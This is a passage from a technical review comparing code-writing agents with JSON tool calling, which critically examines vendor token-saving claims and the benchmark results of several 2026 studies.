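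All 17 models are several generations old, and vendors have trained their successors far more heavily to write code and to call tools. On newer models, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares the formats for single requests, and *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compares them for whole tasks.

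## Figures reported by the developers of code-acting systems

Much of the current case for code actions relies on figures from the companies that build the agents. These figures are newer than the CodeAct experiments and often more striking, with token savings of up to 99.9%. They can show that a design works and how much it saves on a particular task, but not its average effect, because the company chose the task and usually the baseline. Some count only tokens and don't measure whether the agent got the answer right.

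### The two agents in smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents library supports both formats. Its reference page, *Agents*, lists a `CodeAgent`, which is the default and writes Python, and a `ToolCallingAgent`, which writes JSON through the model's native tool calling. Both use the same ReAct loop, in which the model writes its reasoning before each action. The default limit is 20 steps, twice the limit in the CodeAct experiments.

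`CodeAgent` presents each tool as a Python function, including one named `final_answer` that ends the run. The earlier travel program could therefore collect the names instead of printing them, and finish like this:

```python
    if spent > limits[level]:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limits[level]))
final_answer(over)
```

This takes one turn instead of two, because the harness returns the list as the agent's answer. But the model never receives that answer as input, so it can't detect an absurd total. A developer can supply `final_answer_checks`, functions that the harness runs on an answer before accepting it.

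`ToolCallingAgent` is more capable than the JSON agents in the CodeAct experiments. It can run several calls in parallel, and an argument can refer to a stored value by name, with the harness filling in the value. When Hugging Face argued for code in 2024, it wrote that JSON makes it awkward to use one tool's output, such as a generated image, in a later step. `ToolCallingAgent`, its own JSON agent, can now do this. The need to copy a long transcript from one call to the next is therefore partly a limitation of particular harnesses, and a developer can remove it without letting the model write programs.

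### The claim of 30% fewer steps

Hugging Face's best-known figure for code agents comes from the CodeAct study by Wang and colleagues. *Our Transformers Code Agent beats the GAIA benchmark!* (2024), a Hugging Face post about the predecessor of smolagents, credits the study with showing that code needs 30% fewer steps than JSON on average. Wang and colleagues claimed *up to* 30% fewer steps, for their strongest model, and the average over all their models was about 5%.

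Hugging Face then reasoned that 30% fewer steps means 30% fewer generated tokens, so agents cost about 30% less to run. This assumes that every step costs the same. A program is usually longer than a single call, so the tokens the model writes may fall by less than the number of steps, while the tokens it reads may fall by more. The company also said its own experiments had confirmed the advantages of code, but it gave no step counts for them in the post.

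The post's worked example also assumes one structured call per turn. An agent has to run four independent streams of five consecutive actions each, which Hugging Face counts as 20 steps in JSON and one in code. With parallel calls, an agent using JSON needs five steps, since it can advance all four streams together.

The figure of about 30% fewer steps spread further in February 2025, when Hugging Face published *Open-source DeepResearch*, about its open version of a research agent that OpenAI had released the day before. The Decoder's news report *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* presented the reduction as a general property of code agents, although it was the best result from one benchmark.

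### Hugging Face's own benchmark results

The 2024 post reports a new result on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to combine information from web pages, images and files. One question asks which fruits in a particular painting were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. Hugging Face's code agent, using GPT-4o, scored 44.2% on the validation set and 33.3% on the test set. The previous leader on the validation set, built with Microsoft's Autogen framework and OpenAI's function calling, had scored 40%.

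Hugging Face called this a data point in favour of code actions, but it didn't run a JSON version of the same agent. Its agent reused Autogen's file reader and most of its web browser, which makes the two systems more alike than most leaderboard entries. But Hugging Face used its own planning method, in which the main agent summarised the known facts and wrote a new plan every two steps. It found that hiding the previous plan from the model raised the score, so the four-point lead may have little to do with the action format.

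The winning system's main agent wrote Python, but it delegated web searches to a second agent that made JSON calls. Hugging Face explained that JSON works well for strictly sequential tasks, such as scrolling down a page and following a link.

A later post, Hugging Face's *CodeAgents + Structure* (2025), compares the formats more directly. The company tested three agents on GAIA, competition mathematics (MATH) and two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and Frames). The agents were `ToolCallingAgent`, the ordinary `CodeAgent`, and a `CodeAgent` that had to write its reasoning and its program as two fields of a JSON object. Hugging Face charts the scores of all three but gives figures only for the difference between the two code agents. For most capable models, the JSON format added two to seven percentage points on average.

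The comparison with `ToolCallingAgent` is harder to interpret because Hugging Face doesn't state what tools each agent had. Unless `ToolCallingAgent` had a Python tool, only the code agent could run calculations for the mathematics problems.

Hugging Face attributes part of the benefit of JSON wrapping to avoiding parsing errors. The ordinary `CodeAgent` has to find the program within free text, which can fail if the model formats the code block badly or writes two blocks. The company analysed 15,724 runs and found such an error in the first call of 2.4% of them. The runs with this error succeeded 42.3% of the time and took 4.63 steps on average, while the others succeeded 51.3% of the time and took 3.18 steps.

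These parsing errors can't account for much of the improvement. If perfect parsing had raised the success rate of the affected 2.4% of runs by nine points, to match the rest, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.2 points. Parsing errors in later calls may account for more of the improvement, and the separate reasoning field may also help, as Hugging Face suggests. The nine-point gap may overstate the harm from parsing errors, since models that format code badly are probably worse at the tasks in general.

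Wrapping Python code in JSON can reduce small models' performance because they have to get both formats right at once. In Hugging Face's example, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model added a stray quotation mark and comma to a web search, and the program failed. The company recommends the wrapping for models with at least 32 billion parameters and leaves it off by default in smolagents.

### Where the vendors' token savings come from

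Anthropic and Cloudflare report much larger savings than 30%, but against very different baselines:

| Feature | Reported change | Baseline | Task | Success measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code execution with MCP | 150,000 tokens to 2,000 | All tool descriptions loaded at the start | One example, copying a transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce | No |
| Anthropic's tool search, without code | 77,000 tokens to 8,700 | All tool descriptions loaded at the start | None; context before work begins, with over 50 tools | Yes, on separate tests |
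| Anthropic's programmatic tool calling | 43,588 tokens to 27,297 | Structured calls | Unnamed "complex research tasks" | Yes, on two named tests |
| Anthropic's programmatic tool calling with web search | 24% fewer input tokens | Basic search tools | BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA | Yes, 11% better |
| Cloudflare's server for its own API | 1.17 million tokens to about 1,000 | A hypothetical server with a tool for every operation | None | No |

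The largest reductions come mainly from leaving out tool descriptions. In the Google Drive example, Anthropic stores each tool's description as a file. The agent lists the directories, reads the files for the tools it needs, and writes a program that calls those tools. Anthropic attributes the drop from 150,000 to 2,000 tokens to this selective loading but doesn't break down the total. Running code accounts for about a third of the saving if the 150,000 includes the 50,000 tokens that Anthropic estimates for passing a two-hour transcript through the model, and for none of it otherwise.

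An agent that makes structured calls can also load descriptions selectively. With Anthropic's tool search, the developer marks tools as deferred, and the model starts with only a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens. When the model searches, the system adds the full descriptions of three to five matching tools, about 3,000 tokens in total. If all 150,000 tokens in the Google Drive example were descriptions, tool search would cut them to about 3,500, a 97.7% reduction, compared with 98.7% for the code version. For the session in the table, Anthropic reports an 85% reduction, although its own totals give 89%.

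Tool search also raised accuracy without any code actions. On Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of MCP tools, Claude Opus 4 improved from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic had found that models most often failed by choosing the wrong tool or the wrong arguments, especially when tools had similar names. Tool search gives the model a shorter list, with fewer tools to confuse. A code-acting system that looks up its tools gets the same benefit, so its score has to be compared with that of a structured agent that also has tool search.

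Cloudflare's figure of 99.9% comes from a server described in *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens* (Carey, 2026). Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, each performing one operation, such as listing the firewall rules for a website. The server gives the model two tools, `search` and `execute`, instead of a description of every endpoint. Each tool takes a string of JavaScript. The model first writes a program that filters the API's specification, then one that calls the endpoints it has found.

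No agent could have run the baseline for this reduction, although InfoQ (2026), a software news site, called the reduction's practical impact significant. Carey counted the tokens that a server with a tool for each operation would need. He points out that the total, 1.17 million, exceeds the context limit of the most advanced models, so Cloudflare couldn't compare success rates.

The 1,000 tokens also cover only the descriptions of the two tools, not what the model reads afterwards. In Carey's example, a user asks the agent to protect a server from attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent makes four tool calls, and its first search returns ten endpoints. The hypothetical server would use about 470 tokens per endpoint on average, so ordinary tool search could load full descriptions of those ten in about 4,700 tokens, plus 500 for the search tool, which would already be a reduction of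 99.6%. Carey objects that a developer has to maintain and evaluate such a search function. This is a reasonable argument for letting the model write its own searches, but the token count doesn't measure how well either method finds the right endpoint.

### What running the code adds

In the first version of Code Mode, Varda and Pai loaded the whole TypeScript interface into the model's context, so shorter descriptions can't explain their observation that agents handled more tools, and more complex ones. They published no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

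At a later talk, a Cloudflare speaker gave a figure for agents that used the same MCP server in both modes. According to WorkOS, a software company that wrote up the talk, Code Mode used 81% fewer tokens on a complex task involving 31 events. If each event needed its own call, a loop could replace dozens of turns, and we would expect a saving of this size from the earlier arithmetic. However, a task with 31 similar items is close to the best case for a program.

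The 37% reduction in token use that Anthropic reports, from 43,588 to 27,297, is an average over several tasks, so it is more informative than a single example. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that programmatic tool calling raised scores from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark it calls GIA, possibly a misspelling of GAIA. The company doesn't name the model, give the number of questions, or say whether the token counts come from the same runs.

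Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance without many questions. If the runs with and without programs were independent, each condition would need about 1,800 questions for a 95% confidence interval around the retrieval gain to exclude zero, and about 870 for the GIA gain. Comparing the runs question by question could require fewer, but Anthropic didn't publish that comparison. The scores are consistent with a modest benefit, but unless the retrieval test was large, its scores are also consistent with no benefit.

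Anthropic also uses loose figures for the travel task in its announcement. It describes the raw expense data as more than 50 kilobytes in one place and as 200 kilobytes in another, where it claims a reduction to one kilobyte. The program keeps nearly all the data out of the context at either size, but the claimed reduction isn't a measurement.

For web search, Anthropic reports an average improvement of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens, compared with an agent that had basic search tools. The tests were BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, which require multi-step research. This is the strongest of the vendor figures because it covers both success and token use on named benchmarks. The gain probably comes from filtering web pages before the model reads them. A search tool called through structured calls might achieve some of the same benefit if it returned only relevant passages, but the comparison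 doesn't include one.

Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 11% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. From a baseline score of 40%, a relative increase would give 44.4% and a percentage-point gain would give 51%. The token figure covers only input, but an agent that acts in code also uses output tokens to write its programs. At Anthropic's prices, saving 24,000 input tokens pays for only 4,800 extra output tokens, and fewer with caching.

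Anthropic's results vary too much between tasks to give a general estimate. The same feature that saved 37% of tokens on research tasks raised costs by about 8% on τ²-bench without improving the scores. Suppose a deployer's work consists of these two kinds of task, each task costs the same with structured calls, and a 37% token saving lowers the bill by 37%. The feature would then reduce the total bill only if research made up more than about 18% of the tasks. Even if both results are accurate, Anthropic cannot work out a customer's average saving without knowing that customer's mixture of tasks.

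### How deployed products combine the formats

In 2024, Hugging Face predicted that code actions would soon replace JSON as the standard format for agents. Vendors have since adopted code widely, but mostly alongside JSON. Anthropic uses programmatic tool calling in Claude for Excel so that the model can work on spreadsheets with thousands of rows without reading every row. Carey also lists the open-source agent Goose among the products that have adopted the technique. Any agent that can make structured calls can use Cloudflare's server without its own sandbox, because the call contains the program and Cloudflare runs it.

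OpenAI and Anthropic also let the developer choose a route for each tool, through a field that both call `allowed_callers`. In OpenAI's version, a tool can accept direct calls, calls from programs, or both:

```json
{"name": "travel_expenses", "allowed_callers": ["programmatic"]}
{"name": "email_employee",  "allowed_callers": ["direct"]}
{"name": "travel_limit",    "allowed_callers": ["direct", "programmatic"]}
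```

With these settings (shown without the tools' other fields), a program can add up everyone's expenses, but the model has to make a separate structured call to email each person who overspent. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval. If the developer leaves the field out, the tool accepts only direct calls, so developers have to allow calls from programs separately for each tool.

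Anthropic offers the same three choices and the same default, but uses the version name of its code-execution tool instead of "programmatic". It describes the direct setting as steering Claude towards direct calls, which is weaker than a guarantee. The documentation for LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to models from many providers, advises developers to choose one route for each tool. OpenAI supports using both but warns that a general instruction to use programs efficiently isn't enough. It says developers should tell the model which route to use for each stage of the work.

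Some of Anthropic's tools and models don't support programmatic tool calling. According to the company's *Tool reference*, Anthropic's tools for operating a computer or a browser reject calls from programs, which is consistent with the earlier finding on browser control. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, accepts the required version of the code-execution tool but doesn't support programmatic tool calling, so Anthropic tells developers to check each model's listed capabilities before sending a request.

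OpenAI also keeps tool search separate from programs. A running program can't search for more tools, so the model has to load a deferred tool before it starts the program that needs it. This makes planning less flexible, but a developer can test the two sources of savings separately by first adding tool search to structured calls and then allowing programs.

OpenAI gives no performance figures for programmatic tool calling in its guide. It advises developers to decide how good and how well supported an answer has to be, start with direct calls as a baseline, and then compare both approaches on representative tasks. It recommends recording tokens, turns, tool calls, retries, latency and cost, and checking which approach the model used. A developer who allows both might otherwise credit programs with a result that the model reached through direct calls.

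## Tests of whether calls are written correctly

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, by Patel, Sen and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, compares programs with native JSON calls on a public benchmark, so the vendors did not choose the tasks. It covers 14 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between November 2024 and July 2026, and tests only whether a model names the right functions and gives them the right arguments. Wang and colleagues had tested the same thing for single calls on API-Bank, but they used much older models and prompted them to write the JSON. In Patel and Sen's test, the JSON agents use their vendors' own tool calling and can make several calls at once.

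### What the test measures

The requests come from version 4 of the benchmark that Patil and colleagues introduced in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). Each entry holds a user's request, the available functions and the correct calls. Patel's team took 309 entries from eight categories, leaving out those on multi-turn conversations, memory and web search, which make up 1,465 of the benchmark's 5,106 entries according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

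*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) explains that an entry labelled "multiple" offers the model several functions but needs only one call. Only the "parallel" categories need more than one call, and none of those calls uses another's result. By this definition, 181 of the 309 entries need a single call, so loops and variables are not useful for them.

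In the JSON condition, the model receives the function descriptions through the vendor's API. In the code condition, the prompt contains a Python module with one stub per function, and the model must run one script that imports the module and prints what the stubs return. The stubs do no work. They hand back their own arguments, so the travel tool from the earlier example would behave like this:

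```
travel_expenses(employee_id="E07", quarter="Q3")
returns {"travel_expenses": {"employee_id": "E07", "quarter": "Q3"}}
```

The harness stops the agent as soon as the script finishes. A scorer then compares the printed calls with the correct ones, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. An entry counts as correct only if every required call is present with the right arguments. A script that crashes scores zero, and the model gets no chance to repair it.

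### More wins, lower average

These are the scores on the 309 entries and on a smaller test of chained calls. The OpenAI models with dated versions appear in order of release.

| Model | Main test: JSON | Main test: code | Chaining: JSON | Chaining: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
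| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
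| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Average | 78.6% | 77.0% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

On the main test, code matches or beats JSON on 11 of the 14 models, but JSON has the higher average because its leads on the other three are larger on average. Code scored a combined 47.5 percentage points higher than JSON on ten models and tied on Opus 4.8, but it scored a combined 71 points lower on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. Someone who has already chosen a model can look at that model's row instead of either summary.

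Most of the gains are too small, taken individually, to rule out chance. If the runs in the two formats were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's gain would run from about 4 to 17 points. Among the other models, only GPT-5.6 Terra and Sonnet 4.6 would have intervals that exclude zero. Patel and colleagues claim no statistical significance for any single model. In their abstract, they report a gain of 10.6 points for the GPT-5.6 family, but that figure fits only Sol and Terra, since Luna gained 4.2.

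Sol's gain also started from a low JSON score, almost ten points below that of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Code raised Sol to about GPT-4o's JSON score. It is unclear why the newer models did poorly with JSON, so the result may reflect a problem with their JSON calls as much as the merits of code.

The scores by category count against the structural argument for code. Averaged over the models, code scored 14 points lower on the curated requests that need several calls. It did best on "live multiple" entries, which are requests from real users that need one call to one of several functions. There it scored ten points higher. The breakdown may be unreliable, because it prints the same scores for two pairs of categories and lists 24 entries from a category in which EvalScope counts 16.

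Errors in the benchmark add more uncertainty. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit by Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, experts disagreed with BFCL's official verdict on 40 of 200 tasks. The audit covered BFCL's fixed checks of calls and simulated state, and *Notation Matters* (2026) also describes the benchmark's matcher as deterministic. Patel's team mistakenly attribute the 20% error rate to a mode in which a language model judges the answers, and write that their own fixed scorer avoids it. The failures that Vaghasiya and colleagues analyse in detail come from multi-turn tasks, so single requests may have fewer errors. A wrong reference answer would usually lower the scores of both formats.

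### The newline failure

The three large losses share a cause. The script reaches the harness as a string inside a JSON call, and JSON represents a line break inside a string with the two characters `\n`. Decoding turns them into a real line break. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini sent scripts that still contained the two characters after decoding, most likely because they had escaped the break twice:

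```
Works:   "import json\nfrom stubs import travel_expenses"
Fails:   "import json\\nfrom stubs import travel_expenses"
```

In the second case, Python receives a single line with a stray backslash and reports a syntax error before running anything. Scripts that fit on one line are unaffected, so the fault mostly affects requests that need several calls. The prompt tells models to use real line breaks instead of `\n`. That is correct for the finished script, but a line break inside a JSON string must be written as `\n`, so the instruction may have confused some models.

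Without these three models, the averages on the main test are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON. Patel and colleagues interpret the failure as a capability gap and conclude that whether code works depends on a model's generation. They call the three models older and suggest that a fix entered the training data between GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5. But GPT-5.4-mini dates from 17 March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano and twelve days after GPT-5.4, none of which has the problem. The Claude family shows no generational trend either, since every model from the oldest to the newest scores at least as high with code as with JSON.

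A better explanation may be the way the harness wraps the program. In the main test, the model writes Python inside a shell command inside a JSON string. In the published examples from the smaller tests, it passes the Python to a tool called `execute_python`, without a shell command. On the chaining test, which normally needs scripts of several lines, GPT-5.4-mini scored 80.8% with code and GPT-4o 86.5%, while GPT-4.1 kept failing. If the examples are typical of those tests, two of the three models could write multi-line scripts once the wrapping was simpler.

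Patel's team rule out the prompt as the cause because the same prompt worked for GPT-5-nano, but a prompt that works for one model may not suit another. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 more heavily on tools passed through the API's dedicated field, and its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* advises developers against describing tools in the prompt, where the code condition puts its stubs.

Other models and harnesses have similar trouble. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Function call string property is double escaped*, a user describes Gemini doing the same to a C++ program in a function argument. Replacing every escaped line break afterwards was unreliable, because some belonged inside the program's own text. JSON calls can also fail because of their wrapping. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) describes a BFCL scoring set-up that accepts a function's name only under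 the key `name`. A 14-billion-parameter model often wrote `function_name` instead, and accepting that key turned 35 of its 48 apparent regressions into correct answers. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) also recovered correct calls from saved model output, using an extractor that made no repairs and had no access to the answers.

Repeating the test with one of the free-text tools that OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes would show whether this particular wrapper caused GPT-5.4-mini's 24-point loss. If it did, the failures would disappear. An ordinary agent loop would also return the syntax error to the model, which could then try again.

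Newer models can also handle a tool format worse than older ones. In *Better Models* (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 add invented fields to one editing tool's nested JSON, while older Claude models do not. In one long session, Opus 4.8 failed this way about 20% of the time. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained these models in a harness that silently discards surplus fields, so adding them carried no penalty. He couldn't reproduce the fault with a single fresh request, so it probably doesn't explain the BFCL scores.

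### Many calls in one turn

The fan-out test has 32 requests, each needing 7 to 48 independent calls. A request counts as correct only if the model makes every call. Code matched or beat JSON on 13 of 14 models, but ten of those 13 scored 100% in both formats. A perfect score on 32 requests is compatible with a true success rate of 89%.

The only large difference was for GPT-5, which completed 96.9% of the requests with code (± 7.5 points) and 71.9% with JSON (± 14.5 points). With JSON, it began to omit calls when a request needed more than 13, whereas in code one loop can make all the calls.

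Patel and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on larger requests, which needed 60 to 100 calls. With JSON, it got every request right at sizes up to 70 calls, 75% at 72 calls, and none at 100. With code, it got every request right at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls in JSON. In their introduction, Patel and colleagues call the drop a hard structural limit of native tool calling, but in their analysis they more cautiously attribute it to the way Anthropic's models write parallel calls. Even that goes beyond the evidence, because they tested only one Anthropic model at these sizes, and a cap on response length could produce the same drop. A harness can work around the limit by requesting the calls in two batches, which takes another turn.

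JSON used fewer tokens than code up to about 26 calls, and more after that. At 30 calls, JSON used 3,559 tokens and code used 3,380. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 and code used 3,535. Between those points, each extra call added about 85 tokens in JSON and nine in code, which implies that code used roughly 2,100 more tokens than JSON before any calls were added. Code may become cheaper well before it uses fewer tokens. If those 2,100 tokens are all input, the tokens added by each call are all output, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, code becomes cheaper at about six calls.

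### Irrelevant tools

For the third small test, the researchers took 31 requests and offered each model either the relevant functions alone or 128 functions, most of them from unrelated fields. They included a third interface, in which the model finds its tools by looking through files. The averages over the 14 models are:

| Interface | Relevant functions only | 128 functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
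| JSON | 83.6% | 81.3% | −2.3 |
| Code | 72.6% | 78.1% | +5.5 |
| Tools found through files | 54.4% | 22.4% | −32.0 |

JSON is ahead of code in both conditions, although the paper's abstract reports that code "holds stable" while JSON degrades. With 128 functions, JSON scored higher on eight models, code scored higher on four, and the two formats tied on the other two.

Irrelevant functions are unlikely to help a model write code. The three models with the newline failure account for 92% of the total rise, and the average change for the other eleven is about half a point. GPT-5.4-mini alone rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. Patel's team suggest that the richer context helped such models identify the right function, but the longer prompt may just have made the escaping error rarer. Each request accounts for 3.2 points of a model's score, and the 95% intervals for individual scores extend 8 to 17 points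 either side, so a change of two or three points means little for any one model.

The steep drop in accuracy when tools are stored in files matters for designs that save tokens by loading descriptions selectively. The researchers call this condition an internal reference point, not an industry practice, but Anthropic's Google Drive example also stores its tool descriptions as files. A poor search method can evidently reduce accuracy more than a shorter context improves it.

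### Chains without data

The chaining test has 52 requests of 2 to 20 calls each, where each call should use the result of an earlier one. Code scored higher on six models and JSON on seven, with one tie. Sonnet 5 solved eight more requests with code than with JSON, and Haiku 4.5 solved eight fewer.

The paper's tables contradict its claim that all five Anthropic models and the three GPT-5.6 models do at least as well with code as with JSON in all three small tests. On chaining, Haiku 4.5 scored 88.5% (± 8.8 points) with JSON but 73.1% (± 11.7) with code, and Sonnet 4.5 also did slightly worse with code. In the test with irrelevant tools, no Anthropic model scored higher with code in either condition. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra did worse with code on chaining, and Luna did worse with it in the third test.

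Patel and colleagues also report that code's advantage grows with chain length, reaching 18.8 points at 12 calls or more. Only ten of the 52 requests need 13 calls or more, so the 18.8-point figure is based on very few tasks. If it is an average over all 14 models, code must have trailed by roughly eight points on the shorter chains, partly because of GPT-4.1's newline failures.

A further problem is that the chains carry no data. One request asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side has that length. The circumference stub returns only the radius it received, so the published program works out the value separately:

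```python
first = geometry_circumference(radius=7)
side = 2 * math.pi * 7
second = geometry_square_perimeter(side=side)
```

The program never uses `first`. The model has to know the formula and supply the intermediate value itself. This is possible in geometry, but no model can work out Ines Okoro's hotel bill from general knowledge. The travel program from earlier would crash in this test, because `list_employees` would return the department's name instead of 20 people.

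The missing data may also favour code. Python calculates `2 * math.pi * 7` for the model, but with JSON functions that only echo their arguments, the model must do the arithmetic itself, and an early mistake makes every later call wrong. Patel's team attribute code's advantage on long chains to the extra turns that JSON needs, but part of it may come from Python doing the arithmetic.

The time savings depend on the same shortcut, because the harness stopped the code agent before it read its script's output. An agent that had to answer a user would need another turn. On 13 models, code finished the chaining requests in roughly half the time JSON took, with a range from 32% to 96%. GPT-5 was the exception and took 2.8 times as long with code as with JSON. Code also used 1.5 times as many input tokens as JSON on these requests.

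Tests that use stubs returning nothing new can't measure failures that occur when the model guesses the wrong field name in a result it hasn't seen. They also can't measure the effect of a program keeping data, such as 50 lines of expenses, out of the model's context. Both measurements require tools that return real data.

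## Whole tasks with the same tools in both formats

Comparing the formats on whole tasks requires tools that return real data and a way to check the outcome without relying on the agent's account. *Beyond Plain MCP*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rai, has both. Rai built a simulated office with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools for handling invoices, logs, calendars, customer records and the like. A checker inspects the office's data after each run, so an agent that reports closing a support ticket gets credit only if the ticket is closed.

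### A simulated office

Rai wrote down the scoring rules and statistical tests before the final runs, which used 119 held-back tasks. The agents were three models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. All three were compressed and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the plain condition, the model received all 42 tool descriptions and made JSON calls. In the code condition, it started with only two functions: `search`, which returned stubs for matching tools, and `execute`, which ran a Python script and could be used at most three times per task.

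| Model | Success: JSON | Success: code | Tokens per task: JSON | Tokens per task: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code actions used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than structured tool calls. They raised Qwen's success rate by 13.4 percentage points (95% interval 7.6 to 20.2) and Nemotron's by 19.3 (8.4 to 30.3). Gemma's gain of 2.5 points is too small to distinguish from zero.

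The two conditions differ in more than format, because only the code agent looks up its tools. Rai also ran both formats with a *router*, a small model that picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. With the router, switching from JSON to code raised success from 82.4% to 98.3% for Qwen, from 86.6% to 93.3% for Gemma, and from 56.3% to 67.2% for Nemotron. This comparison comes closer to isolating the format, although the code agent could also search the full catalogue if a needed tool was missing, and then fall back on JSON calls. Shortening the tool list helped Nemotron about as much as switching to code did. Adding the router raised its JSON score from 36.1% to 56.3%, while switching to code without the router raised it to 55.5%.

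Rai's main measure combines success, tokens and time in a single *utility* score:

$$U = \text{success} - 0.01 \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{1000} - 0.002 \cdot \text{seconds}$$

With these weights, 1,000 extra tokens or five extra seconds count as much as a one-point fall in the success rate. Code raised Qwen's utility by 0.364, with 0.134 coming from a higher success rate and 0.222 from using fewer tokens. It raised Nemotron's by 0.861, with 0.193 from success and 0.671 from tokens. Most of each gain therefore came from using fewer tokens, and the calculation doesn't discount cached tokens. Both models gained under all five sets of weights that Rai tried, but every set gave tokens some weight.

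The 119 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because Rai generated them from 21 templates by filling in different names and figures. A model that misunderstands a template is likely to fail several of its versions. To estimate the role of chance, Rai repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the difference between the formats. Rai sampled individual tasks in the planned analysis and whole templates in one added later. Sampling templates made the intervals about twice as wide. The interval for Qwen's utility gain, for example, widened from 0.25–0.50 to 0.16–0.65. We would expect intervals that wide from about 30 independent tasks.

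Even so, the intervals for Qwen's and Nemotron's utility gains exclude zero. The success intervals quoted above appear to come from sampling individual tasks. If they also doubled in width, Qwen's would still exclude zero, but Nemotron's would not.

The templates suit code well. They are chains of lookups, totals over logs and invoices, conditional actions, and workflows across several servers, all of which a program can handle in one turn. Rai kept only tasks a reference solver could complete. If that solver is an ordinary program, as seems likely, no task required the model to judge something that code could not. The results can't show how the formats compare when an agent has to read twenty expense notes and decide which excuses are reasonable.

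### Telling the model what a tool returns

Rai's early practice runs gave code a much worse result. Nemotron completed 18.5% of the practice tasks with code and 41.2% with JSON. The stubs at that stage listed each tool's arguments but described its result only as `dict | list`, meaning either a set of named fields or a list. Rai then added a short description of each tool's return value, and later repeated the comparison on the 119 final tasks:

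| Model | JSON | Code without descriptions | Code with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

For Gemma and Nemotron, which format does better depends on these descriptions. Both effects remain distinguishable from zero even when Rai draws whole templates. The descriptions make little difference for Qwen, perhaps because it guesses better or recovers faster from a wrong guess.

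The travel program from earlier shows how a wrong guess causes a failure. It begins with a loop over the employees:

```python
for person in list_employees("engineering"):
    level = person["level"]
```

This works if the tool returns a list of people. Suppose it returns a dictionary instead:

```python
{"employees": [{"id": "E07", "level": "senior"}, ...], "count": 20}
```

Looping over a dictionary in Python produces its field names, so `person` is the text `"employees"` and the next line raises an error. The model can correct the script, but it has used one of its three executions. A program that substitutes a default value for missing fields can produce wrong results without raising an error. If the expense lines store their values under `amount_eur` and the program adds up `line.get("amount", 0)`, every total is zero, and the agent reports that nobody exceeded the budget.

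One extra line in the stub spares the code agent most of this guesswork:

```python
def list_employees(department: str) -> dict | list: ...
# Returns {"employees": [{"id": str, "name": str, "level": str}], "count": int}
```

The descriptions also reduced token use by between 1,600 and 6,100 tokens per task, presumably because the models made fewer failed attempts. But Rai wrote them by hand and refined them on the practice tasks. MCP lets a server declare the structure of its output, but Rai didn't test whether real servers' declarations would work as well. Rai also warns that earlier comparisons without declared return types may have measured the quality of the stubs rather than the agents' ability. A developer whose agent does badly with code may want to check the stubs before giving up on the format.

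### One program or several

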